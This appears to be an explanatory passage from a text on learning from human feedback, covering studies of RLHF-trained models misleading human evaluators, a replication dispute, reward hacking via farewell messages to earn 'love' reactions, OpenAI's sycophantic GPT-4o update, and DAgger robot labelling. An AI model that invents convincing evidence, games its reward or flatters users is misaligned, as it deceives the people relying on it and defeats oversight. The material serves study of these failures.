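In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether such errors increase after training. They used two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a problem. All the models had 7 billion parameters.

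For the reading task, Wen and colleagues trained one policy on a reward model fitted to human judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward model fitted to comparisons by visitors to a public chatbot-testing site. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly used a few simple tests to check programs.

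Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge the outputs. Readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage, while programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they were wrong overall, and how often they approved a wrong output. The approval rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

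| Task and reward | Judgements wrong, before | Judgements wrong, after | Wrong outputs approved, before | Wrong outputs approved, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after the model was trained. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so the evaluators hadn't become careless. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could still pass every test the evaluators wrote.

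A later replication attempt casts doubt on how the models came to do this. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward model in the reading task never received the passage. The policy received only the beginning, which was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of examples, so it could hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

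Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the original restrictions but kept the newer language model, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the learned reward rose. The missing text therefore doesn't explain the whole difference. They did not retest the other two versions. About a third of the programming prompts were also cut short, but they doubted that this explained most of the programming result.

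*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF* includes a reply from the original authors, who defend the restrictions as realistic. They argue that many developers cut long inputs to save computation, and that people with limited time can't check every answer against a long document. Nobody has rerun the human study, so its error rates still show how people judged those particular models. The replication undermines the stronger claim that ordinary RLHF produces such models. Whether it does probably depends on how much labellers and reward models can check, which varies between tasks and developers.

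### Why more comparisons do not correct a labeller's mistakes

The guarantee for learned reward models is about r*, the reward that explains the labeller's choices. Write q for the actual quality of a response and b = r* − q for the amount by which the labeller overrates it. For a policy π and a comparator policy π′,

gap in quality = gap in r* + [average of b over responses from π − average of b over responses from π′].

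Low regret, low hindsight error and good coverage make the first term small but do not limit the second. Training increases the second term whenever the responses that labellers most overrate also score best.

Suppose a prompt has a correct answer with q = 1 and r* = 1, and a persuasive wrong answer with q = 0 and r* = 2. The reward model happens to start with the right qualities, 1 and 0, so the policy gives the correct answer. The developer then collects 1000 comparisons between the two answers, and the labeller prefers the wrong one in about 731. The refitted reward model rates the wrong answer higher by 1, and the policy switches to it. Aggregation has removed the reward model's error relative to r*, but that error was what kept the policy on the correct answer. Another 10,000 comparisons would only make the new estimate more precise, and the reward model's hindsight error would be zero.

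Refitting the reward model corrects an overrated response only if the labeller prefers the alternatives. Here the labeller overrates it too, so new labels repeat the mistake. Labelling the current policy's responses concentrates labels on the responses the labeller is most likely to overrate, because training has selected them for approval. If the evaluators in the reading task had labelled a second round, they would have approved about two thirds of the wrong answers in the table.

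This can happen even with a consistent labeller, if the policy has learned to exploit the labeller's blind spot. A developer might notice drifting standards in the training loss, but the loss wouldn't reveal a constant blind spot.

An expert who names the right action has some protection against persuasion, because they could answer the question from the passage without seeing the policy's argument. A labeller comparing two arguments has to read them, so guarding against persuasion requires labels that contain new information, for instance from tests or from people with more time. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness in a further experiment, the resulting models gave more correct answers and misled evaluators much less often when they were wrong.

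### Rewards from real users

Developers can also learn from a product's users, which avoids any mismatch between users and paid labellers. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would give a response a heart-shaped "love" reaction. Only about 0.1% of messages received one. Across ten earlier chatbot versions that Meta hadn't trained to attract these reactions, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the observed change in reactions.

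Han and colleagues then trained three policies that differed only in the weight of this reward, and randomly assigned users to them.

| Weight on predicted love reactions | Change in love reactions |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

The reward model correctly predicted the direction of the change. But scores from separate reward models for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. Users often leave a love reaction at the end of a friendly conversation, and with too much weight on the reward, the model learned to add repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" More accurate predictions of love reactions wouldn't have prevented this, because the farewells were an effective way to get them.

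OpenAI had a similar problem at a much larger scale in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after the release.

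The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a candid response 1 point above a flattering one, and the user signal scores the flattering one 2 points higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the user signal 0.2, the candid response scores higher by 0.4. If the weights change to 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering one scores higher by 0.2, although neither signal has changed.

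The tests before release did not prevent the mistake. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive user results. Those results reflected much the same kind of approval that the update had rewarded, so they were poor evidence against a fault that users enjoyed.

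Feedback on a deployed model's own responses therefore isn't enough if it measures the wrong thing. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It is unclear how much of the change in the model's behavior came from the ratings, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, released several changes together, and published no test of the update without the new reward.

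### Labelling a robot's mistakes

Human experts may not know the right action in a situation they didn't create. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) asked ten people to teach a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each person first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. They then gave 40 more demonstrations to train one policy and, to train another, labelled 40 of the robot's own attempts in two rounds, as in DAgger. To label the attempts, they watched a half-speed video and used a mouse to indicate what the robot should have done.

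Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for policies trained with labels on the robot's attempts. The policies trained with those labels also had larger errors on held-out data. During its attempts, the robot had often moved into positions where it needed to reverse or turn sharply.

Unfamiliar positions were only part of the difficulty. Five participants later used the mouse to label their own demonstrations, and their labels correlated with their original controller actions at 0.60 for rotation and 0.22 for forward and backward movement. People therefore struggled to name the right action after the fact even in positions they had reached themselves, perhaps because they couldn't see what their correction would do. The result is weaker evidence against DAgger than the success rates suggest, because a better interface might help and two rounds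 are very few for a no-regret method.

In 100 small navigation problems with a simulated expert that made no mistakes, DAgger did better than cloning when the learner was a linear classifier, but the two did equally well when the learner was a large decision tree that could represent the expert's policy.

Laskey and colleagues also construct a problem where DAgger can settle on the worse of two policies, "always left" and "always right". Each episode has three steps. The expert's labels are left, left, left on the left branch and left, right, right on the right branch. An episode that starts with a left turn slips onto the right branch a quarter of the time. On the states it visits, "always left" disagrees with the expert an average of 0.5 times per episode, while "always right" disagrees once.

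Suppose DAgger starts with one demonstration, from the right branch. Most of its labels are "right", so the learner picks "always right", returns to that branch and collects the same three labels in every later round. "Always right" is the best fixed policy on those states, so the learner has no regret, but it never finds the better policy. Cloning recovers if the expert keeps giving demonstrations, because most of them follow the left branch. DAgger's theorem still holds, with a hindsight error of one third, but only because its guarantee depends on the states the learner visited.
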